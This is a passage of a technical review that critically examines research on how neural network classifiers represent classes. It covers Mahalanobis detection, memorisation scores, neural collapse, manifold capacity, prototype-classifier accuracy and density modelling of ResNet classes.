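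The Mahalanobis score is point-wise but depends on a class-wise model, since the class means and $\Sigma$ are computed from all the training images and their labels. If we added a class whose mean equaled the representation of the input that scored −16, and kept $\Sigma$ fixed, that input's score would rise to 0 with no change in its representation.

To use the score as a detector, we choose a threshold that 95% of ordinary test images pass and reject any input below it. Lee and colleagues tried this on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the unusual inputs. They rejected 54.5% of the house numbers using the score, compared with 32.5% using the network's highest class probability. They raised the 54.5% to 96.4% by slightly changing each image to increase its score and using a weighted combination of scores from several layers.

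However, they tuned this detector on a sample that included 1,000 house numbers. When they tuned it on adversarial images instead, it rejected 75.8% of the house numbers, and only 41.9% when the network was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. These lower figures better indicate how the detector would perform in deployment, where we rarely know in advance what the unusual inputs will be.

The argument for the Gaussian model is also inconclusive. If every class is a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, the class probabilities take the same mathematical form as the output of a standard classifier. From this, Lee and colleagues inferred that the representations in a standard classifier might be Gaussian, but other distributions can produce the same output.

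Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the Gaussian model fails in many networks. With SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. With a less accurate transformer (84.5%), it accepted 31.3%. In SwinV2-B, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than they would under the Gaussian model, and the classes differed in how they spread around their means. The detector tended to accept inputs with short vectors, regardless of what they showed. Plain black images often produce small activations, which helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors often accept them.

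Müller and Hein correct this by dividing every vector by its length before computing the means, $\Sigma$ and the score. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. With the correction, one network accepted 18.4% of the NINCO pictures, which they report as a new best result.

### Leaving the input out of training

The memorisation score compares networks trained with an example to networks trained without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it for a training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

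$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

where $h$ is the trained network and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose that networks trained with a certain photograph label it correctly in 95% of runs, and networks trained without it do so in 20%. Its memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. For a typical photograph of a cat, the other cats are enough to learn from, so both figures might be 95% and the score 0.

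The score is computed only from predictions, so it measures behaviour rather than the representation. It also describes a training procedure and a dataset more than any single network.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the 50,000 training images, because leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs. Each image was in the training set for about 2,800 networks and absent for about 1,200, so the same runs gave an estimated score for every image. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images (36%) scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

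The method still takes a lot of computation, and researchers are still looking for shortcuts. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image classifiers in scientific fields, computes the score only for the hardest 5% of training examples, assuming that the rest differ little. If the scientific datasets resemble CIFAR-100, this shortcut would miss most of the memorised examples.

As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100, kept its penultimate representations, and retrained only the last layer on each 70% subset. The number of images with memorisation scores above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The ResNet50 had already been trained on every image, and its representations of the memorised ones were close to those of others in their class, so a new last layer could classify them without training on them. They conclude that most memorisation happens in the representation,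 before the last layer.

Baldock and colleagues link their results to an earlier claim that early layers generalise and later layers memorise. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, 2023) found instead that memorisation often depends on a small set of neurons that may be spread across the layers.

### The long-tail hypothesis

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) proposes that training produces so much memorisation because many datasets have a long tail of rare types, some with a single example in the training set. A network can do well on such a type only by memorising that example. Nothing in the data distinguishes a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so the most accurate networks will memorise both.

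This predicts that some memorised training images should each improve accuracy on particular test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images in CIFAR-100. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some of this effect comes from a flaw in the dataset, because the strongest pairs were nearly always duplicates or photographs from the same session. But over 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed similar things without coming from the same set of photographs.

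Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, test the hypothesis with a measure taken from the representation. They assign each training image a second label at random and train an extra output layer to predict it from the network's representation. The random label has nothing to do with what the image shows, so the extra layer can predict it only if the representation preserves details that distinguish the image from others. They can also train the rest of the network to remove those details.

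Removing them raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, but it did not help on small subsets of ImageNet and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. In a version of ImageNet with few examples of some classes, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. These results support the hypothesis for sparse data and suggest that memorisation can hurt accuracy more than it helps when examples are plentiful.

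Becker and colleagues also compared the two measures image by image on CIFAR-100 and found a correlation of only 0.08, although their own score was stable for each image across repeated estimates. They argue that Feldman and Zhang's score measures generalisation. Trained networks fit nearly all their training images, so the score is close to 1 minus the accuracy on an image when it is left out of training, as Feldman and Zhang also note. Their score is therefore good for finding images whose labels cannot be predicted from the rest of the dataset, but it is a poor measure of how much detail about an image the representation keeps.

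### Is an oddity private or shared?

An image with a high memorisation score may be a rare but valid example or a mistake, and the score does not distinguish between them. *APEX* (2026) repeats a warning that mixing the two makes memorisation hard to interpret, because they affect generalisation and privacy differently. Cleaning a dataset by deleting high-scoring images would remove rare, valid examples along with the mistakes.

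A low score also doesn't rule out memorisation. Becker and colleagues point out that two similar images, unlike anything else in the dataset, will not score highly even if the network memorises both. Suppose the photograph with a score of 0.75 has a near-duplicate that is just as useful for training. Leaving out only the photograph then changes nothing, so its exact score is 0. With Feldman and Zhang's 70% subsets, the duplicate is present in 70% of the runs that leave the photograph out. Accuracy across all the runs without the photograph averages 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20% = 72.5%, so the estimated score is about 0.23. With two duplicates, it drops to about 0.07.

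Neither prediction depth nor the Mahalanobis score shows whether an unusual input belongs to a group of similar inputs. Baldock and colleagues found that networks process rare subgroups much like ambiguous images, so a high prediction depth could indicate either. A photograph far from every class mean gets the same low Mahalanobis score whether it is isolated or has a hundred similar photographs around it.

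Removing some images from a dataset can also change how vulnerable the others are to a privacy attack. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the outliers most vulnerable to one such attack and retrained. Other examples that had been safe became vulnerable to the same attack.

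## What do a class's mean and spread describe?

The Mahalanobis score compares a single input with the class means and a covariance matrix. Means and covariances also describe how a layer represents each class as a whole.

### Splitting the variation into two parts

Let $h_{i,c}$ be the representation of input $i$ in class $c$, and suppose that every class has the same number of inputs. Write $\mu_c$ for the mean of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ for the global mean, the average over all inputs. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ are

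$$\Sigma_W = \text{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \text{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

The total covariance $\Sigma_T$ has the same form but uses each input's deviation from the global mean. It equals the sum of the other two:

$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B$$

This is because each input's deviation from the global mean equals $(h_{i,c}-\mu_c) + (\mu_c-\mu_G)$. Multiplying this sum by itself gives the two terms above plus cross terms, which average to zero because deviations from a class mean sum to zero within the class.

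For example, a layer might have one unit, with activations 1 and 3 for class A and 7 and 9 for class B. The class means are 2 and 8, and the global mean is 5. Every input is 1 away from its class mean, so the within-class variance is 1. Each class mean is 3 away from the global mean, so the between-class variance is 9. The inputs are 4, 2, 2 and 4 away from the global mean, so the total variance is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10.

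The labels affect how the total variance is split within and between classes, but not the total itself. If activations 1 and 9 belonged to class A and 3 and 7 to class B, both class means would be 5, and all of the variance would be within the classes. The means could not distinguish A from B, even though B's activations all lie between A's.

In the earlier table of cats and dogs, most of the variation is within the classes. The total variance, summed over the three units, is 8, of which 6 is within the classes and 2 is between them.

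### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the spread within each class almost vanishes in image classifiers when training continues long after they stop making mistakes on the training images. They call this neural collapse. It is unrelated to "model collapse", which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as a failure of generative models caused by training them on their own output.

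Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They used the same number of images for every class and did not use data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images. Training ran for 300 or 350 passes through the data. They defined the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because mislabelled images can keep a network from reaching 100%.

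Neural collapse has four properties:

| Property | What happens | Measurement, which falls towards zero | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Representations gather at their class means | Within-class covariance relative to between-class covariance | Training |
| NC2 | Class means become equally long and equally spaced, as seen from the global mean | Variation in their lengths and in the angles between them | Training |
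| NC3 | The last layer's weights for each class point along that class's mean | Distance between the weights and the means, after rescaling both | Training |
| NC4 | The network predicts the class with the nearest mean | Share of images for which the two disagree | Test |

The measure of NC1 is $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Sigma_B$. For the one-unit example it is (1/9)/2, or about 0.06. The pseudoinverse acts as an inverse only in the directions in which the class means differ, at most $C-1$ of them. Variation in other directions doesn't affect the score, so the score could reach zero while the members of a class still differed.

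For NC2, Papyan and colleagues also checked that the cosine between any two class means approaches $-1/(C-1)$, the only value that equal spacing allows. The class means, measured from the global mean, add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and the same cosine $a$ between every pair, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)a$, which is zero only when $a = -1/(C-1)$. With two classes, the means point in opposite directions. With three they are 120 degrees apart, and with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 they are about 96 degrees apart. At full collapse, the mean for cats is as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks, so the means no longer contain any information about which classes look alike.

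NC3 and NC4 are not independent of the first two properties. Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, an optimal last layer must also satisfy NC3 and NC4. The step from NC3 to NC4 comes from expanding the squared distance between a representation $h$ and a class mean:

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2 - 2\,(h-\mu_G)\cdot(\mu_c-\mu_G) + \lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2$$

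The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last term when the class means have the same length. The nearest class mean is then the one whose inner product in the middle term is largest. When the weights point along the class means, the last layer predicts the same class.

### What does neural collapse establish?

Under these training conditions, a class mean summarizes well how the last layer represents the class's training images. The NC4 result extends to test images, but it only concerns which mean is nearest. A test image can be far from the cat mean even if that is the nearest mean, and it may not show a cat.

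*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on its training images but not on its test images. It also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or new tasks.

Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse improves generalisation, but their evidence for this is weak. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, including from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet on ImageNet. They also chose each network's learning rate by its test error in the last epoch, which favours the last epoch in this comparison. Even a fair comparison would show only that accuracy and collapse rose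 together.

A mislabelled training image that the network has learned to fit will also approach the mean of its given class, so collapse on the training images does not show that their labels are right. Similarly, the memorised images in Feldman and Zhang's ResNet50 lay near others in their class.

Collapse can also be partial. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of collapse appear before the terminal phase of training and gradually strengthen during it. The small variation that remains may still separate groups within a class.

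Finally, the experiments covered only the last layer, so they tell us nothing about how the classes come apart in earlier layers.

### Class manifolds and capacity

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) develops a way to measure how separable classes are at any layer. It treats all the representations of one object or class as a cloud, called a manifold, and calculates how many clouds can be separated at that layer.

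Suppose a layer has $N$ units and we assign each of $P$ classes at random to one of two groups. We then look for a flat boundary that separates the two groups' clouds. In large layers, such a boundary almost always exists when $P/N$ is below a critical value, called the capacity, and almost never exists above it.

If each class is a single point, the capacity is 2. For example, there are 16 ways to assign four points in a two-unit layer to two groups. A line through the origin can produce 8 of them, as long as no two points lie on the same line through the origin. In larger layers, a flat boundary can also produce half of the assignments when there are twice as many points as units.

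The capacity is lower when each cloud has more than one point. A layer with 1,000 units can separate about 2,000 single-point classes, but only about 20 classes of 100 unrelated points each. If each class instead fills an unbounded flat region with $D$ dimensions, the capacity is $1/(D+\tfrac{1}{2})$, so the layer can separate about 49 classes with 20 dimensions each.

Real classes lie between these extremes. To measure them, Chung and colleagues use the points that determine the boundary. In each assignment, a class contributes at most one such point, called its anchor point, which lies in the cloud or between its members. A different assignment gives a different anchor point. The manifold radius measures how widely a class's anchor points spread, relative to the distance between classes, and the manifold dimension measures how many directions they spread in. The capacity is close to that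 of balls with this radius and dimension.

These measures leave out variation that does not affect the boundary. In many realistic cases, the manifold dimension is much lower than the dimension calculated from the covariance.

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, applied these measures to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. For AlexNet, they analysed 50 classes at a time, using the top-scoring 10% of images in each. The manifold dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, while the radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8.

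Most of the gain in capacity came in the last few layers. The dimension rose in the intermediate layers before it fell, so a class can become more complicated before it becomes easier to separate.

Training accounts for most of the improvement, since the same network with random weights barely raised the capacity. When Cohen and colleagues shuffled the images among the classes, capacity, radius and dimension stayed the same from layer to layer. At the pixel level, the real classes were about as hard to separate as the shuffled ones.

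The top-scoring images are presumably easier than average, but Cohen and colleagues also ran the analysis on all of the roughly 1,000 images in each class. Absolute capacity was lower, as expected for larger clouds, but the improvement relative to shuffled classes was greater.

Capacity measures success at the artificial task of separating classes that have been randomly divided into two groups, whereas a classifier has to pick one class out of many. The original theory also assumes that the clouds have unrelated positions and orientations. Cohen and colleagues extended it to correlated classes. Even then, a high capacity does not show which classes the network confuses.

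### Spread in the direction of other classes

A radius measures how far a class spreads but not in which directions. Suppose one class has its mean at (4, 0, 0) and another has its mean at (0, 4, 0). To classify an input, we scale each mean to length 1, take its inner product with the input's representation, and choose the class with the larger score. The two scores are the first two coordinates of the representation.

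In this example, a point's first coordinate is its score for the first class and its second is its score for a rival class. If the first class has two members at (4, 0, 5) and (4, 0, −5), each scores 4 for its own class and 0 for the rival, so both are classified correctly. If the members are at (4, 5, 0) and (4, −5, 0) instead, the first scores 5 for the rival and is misclassified. The mean and total spread are the same in both cases, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50% because the spread now lies along the coordinate that gives the rival's score.

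Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, found that spread of this harmful kind is common. They studied 36 pretrained models with this rule, known as a prototype classifier:

| Models | Data | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 vision models | ImageNet photographs | 1,000 objects |
| 14 language models that predict the next word | TinyStories, short synthetic children's stories | 320 words |
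| 4 language models that fill in a masked word | TinyStories | 320 words |
| 3 audio models | VGGSound clips from web video | 310 sounds |

Many of these models had never trained on the class labels, and they were far from neural collapse. Avidan and colleagues define the radius $R$ of a class by

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{average squared distance from the class mean}}{\text{squared length of the class mean}}$$

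after standardising every unit, so that the length of a class mean is its distance from the global mean. This is a simpler quantity than the manifold radius of Chung and colleagues. Classes A and B in the one-unit example have a radius of 1/3 if we centre the activations. At full collapse the radius would be 0. In DINOv3 7B, a vision model trained without labels, the average radius was 1.5, so the squared spread was more than twice the squared length of the mean.

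Avidan and colleagues calculate that if this spread pointed in random directions, accuracy would stay near 100% until the radius reached about 20. The largest radius in DINOv3 7B was 4.3, yet the model's actual accuracy was 85.5%. Radius alone could not explain the differences in accuracy between classes either. Among 89 classes with radii between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%.

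To test whether direction was responsible, they randomly rotated each class's deviations from its mean. This preserves the mean, the radius and all the distances between members of the class, but changes the directions in which the class spreads. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%, and it reached at least 99.9% in the other models for which they report this test.

### Predicting accuracy from a few class means

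As expected, errors come from variation along the class means, because the prototype classifier uses nothing else. The more informative findings are that this variation is so large and that only a few rival classes matter for each class.

Their theory breaks an input's score into parts. If we divide all scores by the length of the true class's mean, the score for class $\mu$ is

$$t_\mu = g_\mu + R\,\sigma_\mu s_\mu$$

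Here $g_\mu$ is the cosine between the means of class $\mu$ and the true class $k$ (so $g_k = 1$), $\sigma_\mu^2$ is the share of the within-class variance along the mean of class $\mu$, and $s_\mu$ is the input's deviation in that direction, in standard deviations. The input is classified correctly if its score is highest for class $k$.

With one rival and Gaussian deviations, the probability of a correct answer is

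$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-g_\mu}{R\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\sigma_\mu^2-2\rho_\mu\sigma_k\sigma_\mu}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho_\mu$ is the correlation between $s_k$ and $s_\mu$. We can put in the class averages for DINOv3 7B and each class's worst rival: $R = 1.5$, $g_\mu = 0.289$, $\sigma_k = 0.241$, $\sigma_\mu = 0.120$ and $\rho_\mu = 0.038$. The fraction is then about 1.8, which gives a 96% chance of beating that rival. A random rotation spreads the variance evenly over the model's 4,096 dimensions, so both $\sigma$ values drop to about 1/64. The fraction rises to about 21, and errors all but disappear.

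The full theory combines the 20 strongest rivals of each class, those with the largest $\sigma_\mu$. Without correction, it overestimates accuracy, predicting an average of 73.4% across the 36 models when the actual average was 67.2%. Extreme deviations are more common than under a Gaussian, and they cause most of the errors. Avidan and colleagues therefore multiply all the radii in a model by one fitted number, which averages 1.16. With this correction, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy across classes was 0.951 for DINOv3 7B, 0.955 for the language model Qwen3-32B and above 0.93 for every model.

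The fitted number accounts for much of the match in average accuracy, because it was chosen to fit the observed accuracies. It can't account for most of the differences between classes, since it is the same for every class in a model. The theory predicts accuracy only in a limited sense, because its inputs come from the same representations whose accuracy it reproduces. The results therefore do not show that it can forecast accuracy on a new dataset.

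The rivals tend to be plausible. For "leopard" they include snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah. For "flute" they include oboe and bassoon, but also "stage", which often appears in the same photographs. In DINOv3 7B, one rival was on average the strongest competitor for more than half of a class's images, and about 14 rivals together accounted for 90% of them.

We could also choose rivals by the closeness of their class means, without using the spread, but this works less well. To come within one percentage point of the accuracy with all classes present, the median model needed 87 rivals chosen this way, compared with 54 chosen by $\sigma_\mu$. To come within five points, it needed 14 with either method. The means are enough for a rough list of rivals, but the spread helps identify the rest.

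### Larger models and deeper layers

Larger models are more accurate, but not always because their classes are tighter:

| Model and layer | Average radius | Spread along the worst rival's mean ($\sigma_\mu$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-S (21 million parameters) | 1.68 | 0.172 | 70.6% |
| DINOv3 ViT-H+ (840 million) | 1.29 | 0.164 | 85.5% |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B (7 billion) | 1.50 | 0.120 | 85.5% |
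| Qwen3-0.6B, best layer | 1.98 | 0.241 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, best layer (61 of 64) | 2.20 | 0.175 | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, final layer | 2.10 | 0.224 | 47.0% |

In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose with model size even though the average radius also grew. Within Qwen3-32B, the final layer had a smaller radius than layer 61, but its accuracy was almost ten points lower. In both comparisons, the more accurate representation had less of its spread along the worst rival's mean.

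Avidan and colleagues also conclude that larger models shift variation towards the class's own mean, because $\sigma_k$ grows relative to $\sigma_\mu$. Judging by the class averages, this describes DINOv3 better than Qwen3. In Qwen3, the share of spread along the class's own mean also seems to shrink, but more slowly than the share along the rival's mean.

All of these accuracies come from the prototype classifier. A trained linear classifier can use directions that the class means miss, and on held-out data it was more accurate by an average of 4.7 percentage points in the vision models, 6.3 in the models that predict the next word, and 12.1 in the models that fill in masked words. In the masked-word models, the two classifiers' per-class accuracies had a correlation of only 0.58. The class means and the spread along them leave out much of what separates one word from another in these models,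 and Avidan and colleagues do not yet know what structure is missing.

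## Do networks represent all classes in the same way?

Avidan and colleagues found that classes with nearly the same radius can differ greatly in accuracy, so classes must differ in more than how widely they spread. Jamroż and Kurdziel found that classes fall into two separate groups in residual networks, where each block adds its output to its input. They suggest that the classes in one group consist of several compact clumps. Świder later looked for groups of classes with a different method and did not find any.

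### Estimating the density of a class

A ResNet processes an image in four stages, each with a coarser grid of activations than the last. Jamroż and Kurdziel averaged each channel's activations over the grid at the end of every stage, which gives a vector of up to 2,048 numbers for each image at each stage. They did this for ResNet18 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 and on Mini-ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet photographs in 100 classes. Each dataset had 50,000 training images, or about 500 per class.

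Estimating a density in 2,048 dimensions takes a lot of computation, so they used a singular value decomposition to keep only the directions that carry most of the variation. This left 16 directions in stages 1 and 2, and 64 in stages 3 and 4.

They then fitted a separate Dirichlet-process mixture of Gaussians to each class at each stage. This model describes a class as a set of Gaussian components, each with its own mean and covariance, and the data help determine how many components there are. *A Bayesian Nonparametrics View into Deep Representations* (Jamroż, Kurdziel and Opala, 2020) had used the same model on the filters of convolutional networks and found that networks trained on random labels learn much more complex features than networks trained on real labels.

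The fitting works by repeated reassignment:

1. Start with every image assigned to some component.
2. Take an image out of its component and assign it again at random. Its chance of joining an existing component is proportional to the number of images there, multiplied by how well that component's cloud fits the image. Its chance of starting a new component is proportional to a number $\alpha$, multiplied by how well the prior (the model's assumptions before it sees the data) fits the image.
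3. Repeat this for all the images many times, updating $\alpha$ along the way, and keep some of the later assignments.

With $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of components under the prior is about ln 501, or roughly 6, for 500 images. Jamroż and Kurdziel made 400 passes over each class, reassigning images in blocks of four. They discarded the first 320 passes and kept every fourth one after that. Each of the 20 remaining assignments defines a density, and the class-conditional density $p$ is the average of these 20 densities.

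To measure how complex a class is, they compared $p$ with a simple reference $q$. This is a single Gaussian with the same mean as the class and the same variance in each dimension, but with no correlation between dimensions. The relative entropy is the average gap between the two log densities at points drawn from $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \text{Ave}_{x \sim p}\,[\log p(x) - \log q(x)]$$

Suppose half of a class lies near −1 on a single axis and half near 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reference Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density is highest at 0, where there are no images. The relative entropy is 1.6, using natural logarithms, compared with 0 for a class that is a single Gaussian.

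### Two groups in the last two stages

Jamroż and Kurdziel computed the log density of every training image under the model for its own class. In stages 3 and 4, the class averages clustered around two very different values, and they divided the classes into two groups at the widest gap between neighbouring averages. The standard deviation within a class was typically about ten times smaller in the high-density group than in the low-density group. This pattern appeared in both datasets and both ResNets, but not in stages 1 and 2, so they conclude that it does not come from low-level features of the images.

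Jamroż and Kurdziel infer that the high-density classes are made up of compact components with space between them, rather than of images that all lie close together. The average distance between two images of the same class was no smaller in the high-density group, but the relative entropy was much larger.

They repeated the analysis on a plain eight-layer convolutional network without residual connections. The two groups did not appear in any layer, so the datasets alone cannot explain them. But this network also had fewer layers than either ResNet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the residual connections. A plain network of similar depth would have been a better control.

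Jamroż and Kurdziel also tested two other architectures with residual connections, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and an MLP-Mixer (Mixer-B/16), which uses neither convolution nor attention. They took versions pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on the two datasets. The early layers showed no unusual structure. Some deeper layers had the two groups, but in others the log densities varied relatively little within every class. This gives some support to the idea that residual connections matter, but it doesn't explain why only some of the deeper layers have the groups. Because of the computation required, they did not test whether the groups in these networks are related to memorisation or robustness.

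### Where do the classes come apart?

Jamroż and Kurdziel also used relative entropy to compare the densities of different classes, separately for images with memorisation scores above 0.9, a similar number with the lowest scores, and a random selection. In all three sets, the classes became distinct mostly between stages 2 and 3. The classes were slightly less distinct for the memorised images but otherwise followed the same pattern, so memorisation did not seem to occur in a particular part of the network.

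However, the number of dimensions also rises from 16 to 64 between stages 2 and 3. Adding dimensions to the same data can increase the relative entropy between two classes but never reduce it, so some of the jump may come from the added dimensions.

A second experiment agreed with the first, though it used the same numbers of dimensions. It fitted the densities without some of the images, then assigned each of these images to the class with the highest density, adjusted for how common the class was. The densities were good enough to recover the classes of the held-out images, and the results at each stage were consistent with the relative entropies. This shows that the densities contain information about the classes, but not that any class consists of separate components.

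### Memorisation and robustness

To relate density to memorisation, Jamroż and Kurdziel sorted the training images by log density and divided them into 50 equal bins. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, they used Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation scores. They estimated the other scores themselves, training 2,000 networks for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

Average memorisation fell as density rose among the low-density classes, which makes sense if a denser region contains more images that resemble each other. It jumped at the transition to the high-density classes, then stayed about the same regardless of density. The researchers see this as support for Feldman's long-tail hypothesis, because a class made of several small groups would contain more images that the network can learn only by memorising.

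The jump between bins is weaker evidence than it seems that the high-density classes are memorised more. The last bins before the jump contain the most typical images of the low-density classes, which are the least memorised images in those classes, while the bins after it contain a broader mixture of images from the high-density classes. Suppose that memorisation scores in the low-density classes fall steadily from 0.6 to 0.1 as density rises, while those in the high-density classes average 0.35 at every density. The plot would show a jump from 0.1 to 0.35 at the transition, even though both groups average 0.35. Jamroż and Kurdziel conclude that images in the high-density classes are memorised more than images of intermediate density. Testing whether the classes themselves differ would require the average score for each class.

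For each bin, they also trained a network without that bin's images and tested it on them. The networks' performance closely matched the memorisation scores, but this adds little because those scores already depend mostly on accuracy on left-out images.

The robustness tests used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image (100,000 in these tests) and takes the class that the network predicts most often. This smoothed prediction comes with a certified radius. No change to the image within that radius can alter the prediction, except with a small probability that the certificate is wrong. The method can abstain if the result is too uncertain.

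For each bin, they trained a smoothed classifier without the bin's images and then tested it on them. At the transition to the high-density classes, the certified radius and the accuracy score dropped abruptly, and abstentions became slightly more common. We would expect this if a small change could push an image out of a compact component. But the bins are the same as before, so this may also compare typical images from one group with a mixture from the other. The radius also describes the smoothed classifier, whose predictions can differ from the original network's.

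### Does high density mean separate clumps?

The high density and the high relative entropy are not independent pieces of evidence. If $p$ fits a class well, and $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the class in dimension $d$, the average log density of its images is approximately

$$\text{Ave}\,[\log p(x)] \approx D(p \,\|\, q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d \log(2\pi e\,\sigma_d^2)$$

The last term depends only on the variance in each dimension, so if two classes have the same variances, the one with the higher average log density must have the higher relative entropy. Equal average distances between images do not quite guarantee this, because average distance reflects the total variance rather than the variance in each dimension. Still, much of the second finding follows from the first.

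A class can also have all three properties (high density, high relative entropy and ordinary distances between its images) without any clumps. Suppose that a class has two dimensions, each with a variance of 1. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and the class is Gaussian, the relative entropy is 0. If their correlation is 0.98, the class is a single narrow band along the diagonal, and the relative entropy is

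$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-0.98^2) \approx 1.6$$

As with the two clumps at −1 and 1, the average squared distance between images is unchanged, but the density is higher because the images occupy a smaller area. The high relative entropy therefore does not show that the high-density classes are "vastly more non-Gaussian", as Jamroż and Kurdziel put it. They could have separated non-Gaussianity from correlation by using a reference Gaussian with the full covariance of the class.

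The number of components is more direct evidence, and the fitted models used many more of them for the high-density classes. But Jamroż and Kurdziel do not report the counts because they consider them unreliable. A Dirichlet-process mixture can estimate a density accurately without converging to the right number of components, even with unlimited data. Jamroż and colleagues had given a similar warning about their own counts. For example, a mixture may use several Gaussians to cover one curved cloud with no gaps.

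### Could the fitting have produced the two groups?

A Gaussian in 16 dimensions has 152 parameters, 16 for the mean and 136 for the covariance. In 64 dimensions it has 2,144. With about 500 images per class, a mixture with many components in 64 dimensions has few images to estimate each covariance from.

Chandra, Canale and Dunson (2020), in *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering*, proved that, under certain conditions, as the number of dimensions grows and the number of points stays fixed, such mixtures end up either putting all the points in one component or giving each point its own, whatever groups the data contain. The first happens when each component has its own covariance, under a common type of prior, and the second when all components share one covariance, under a slightly different prior. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary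 Profiles* (2025) proves a similar result for yes-or-no data, so the problem is not limited to Gaussians.

Jamroż and Kurdziel took their prior from the 2020 study *A Bayesian Nonparametrics View into Deep Representations*. According to its supplement, each component has its own covariance, and the prior's degrees of freedom equal the number of dimensions plus 2. This matches the form that leads to a single component, but the theorem doesn't explain their result. It applies in the limit of very many dimensions, and here there are more images than dimensions. It also predicts a single component for each class, not two groups of classes.

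But Chandra and colleagues conjecture that the behaviour can set in quickly as dimensions are added. If it has partly set in at 64 dimensions, the model might describe a class with a few broad components until its structure is strong enough, then split it into many. Classes that differ only by degree could then appear to form two groups. The groups also appear in exactly the stages where Jamroż and Kurdziel kept 64 directions, so we can't tell whether the depth of the stage or the number of dimensions causes them.

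The small variation in log density within the high-density classes is another possible sign of a problem. They scored the densities on the same images they had used to fit them. Suppose a component contains at most 65 images in 64 dimensions. If we estimate its mean and covariance from those images alone, they will normally all lie at the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean and so have the same log density under that component, whatever they show. The prior weakens this effect but might not remove it. Splitting a class of 500 images into eight components brings the average size below 65.

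The size of the standard deviations could help settle this. For points drawn from a 64-dimensional Gaussian, the log density has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{64/2}$, or about 5.7, whatever the Gaussian's covariance. Several well-separated Gaussians of equal size and weight give the same value. The standard deviations of the two groups of classes differ about tenfold, so at least one group must be far from 5.7. Much higher values in the low-density classes would suggest many extreme images, while much lower values in the high-density classes would suggest overfitting.

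A few further checks would be more decisive:

| Check | Result that would suggest an artefact |
|---|---|
| Replace each class with 500 random points from one Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, then refit | Two groups still appear |
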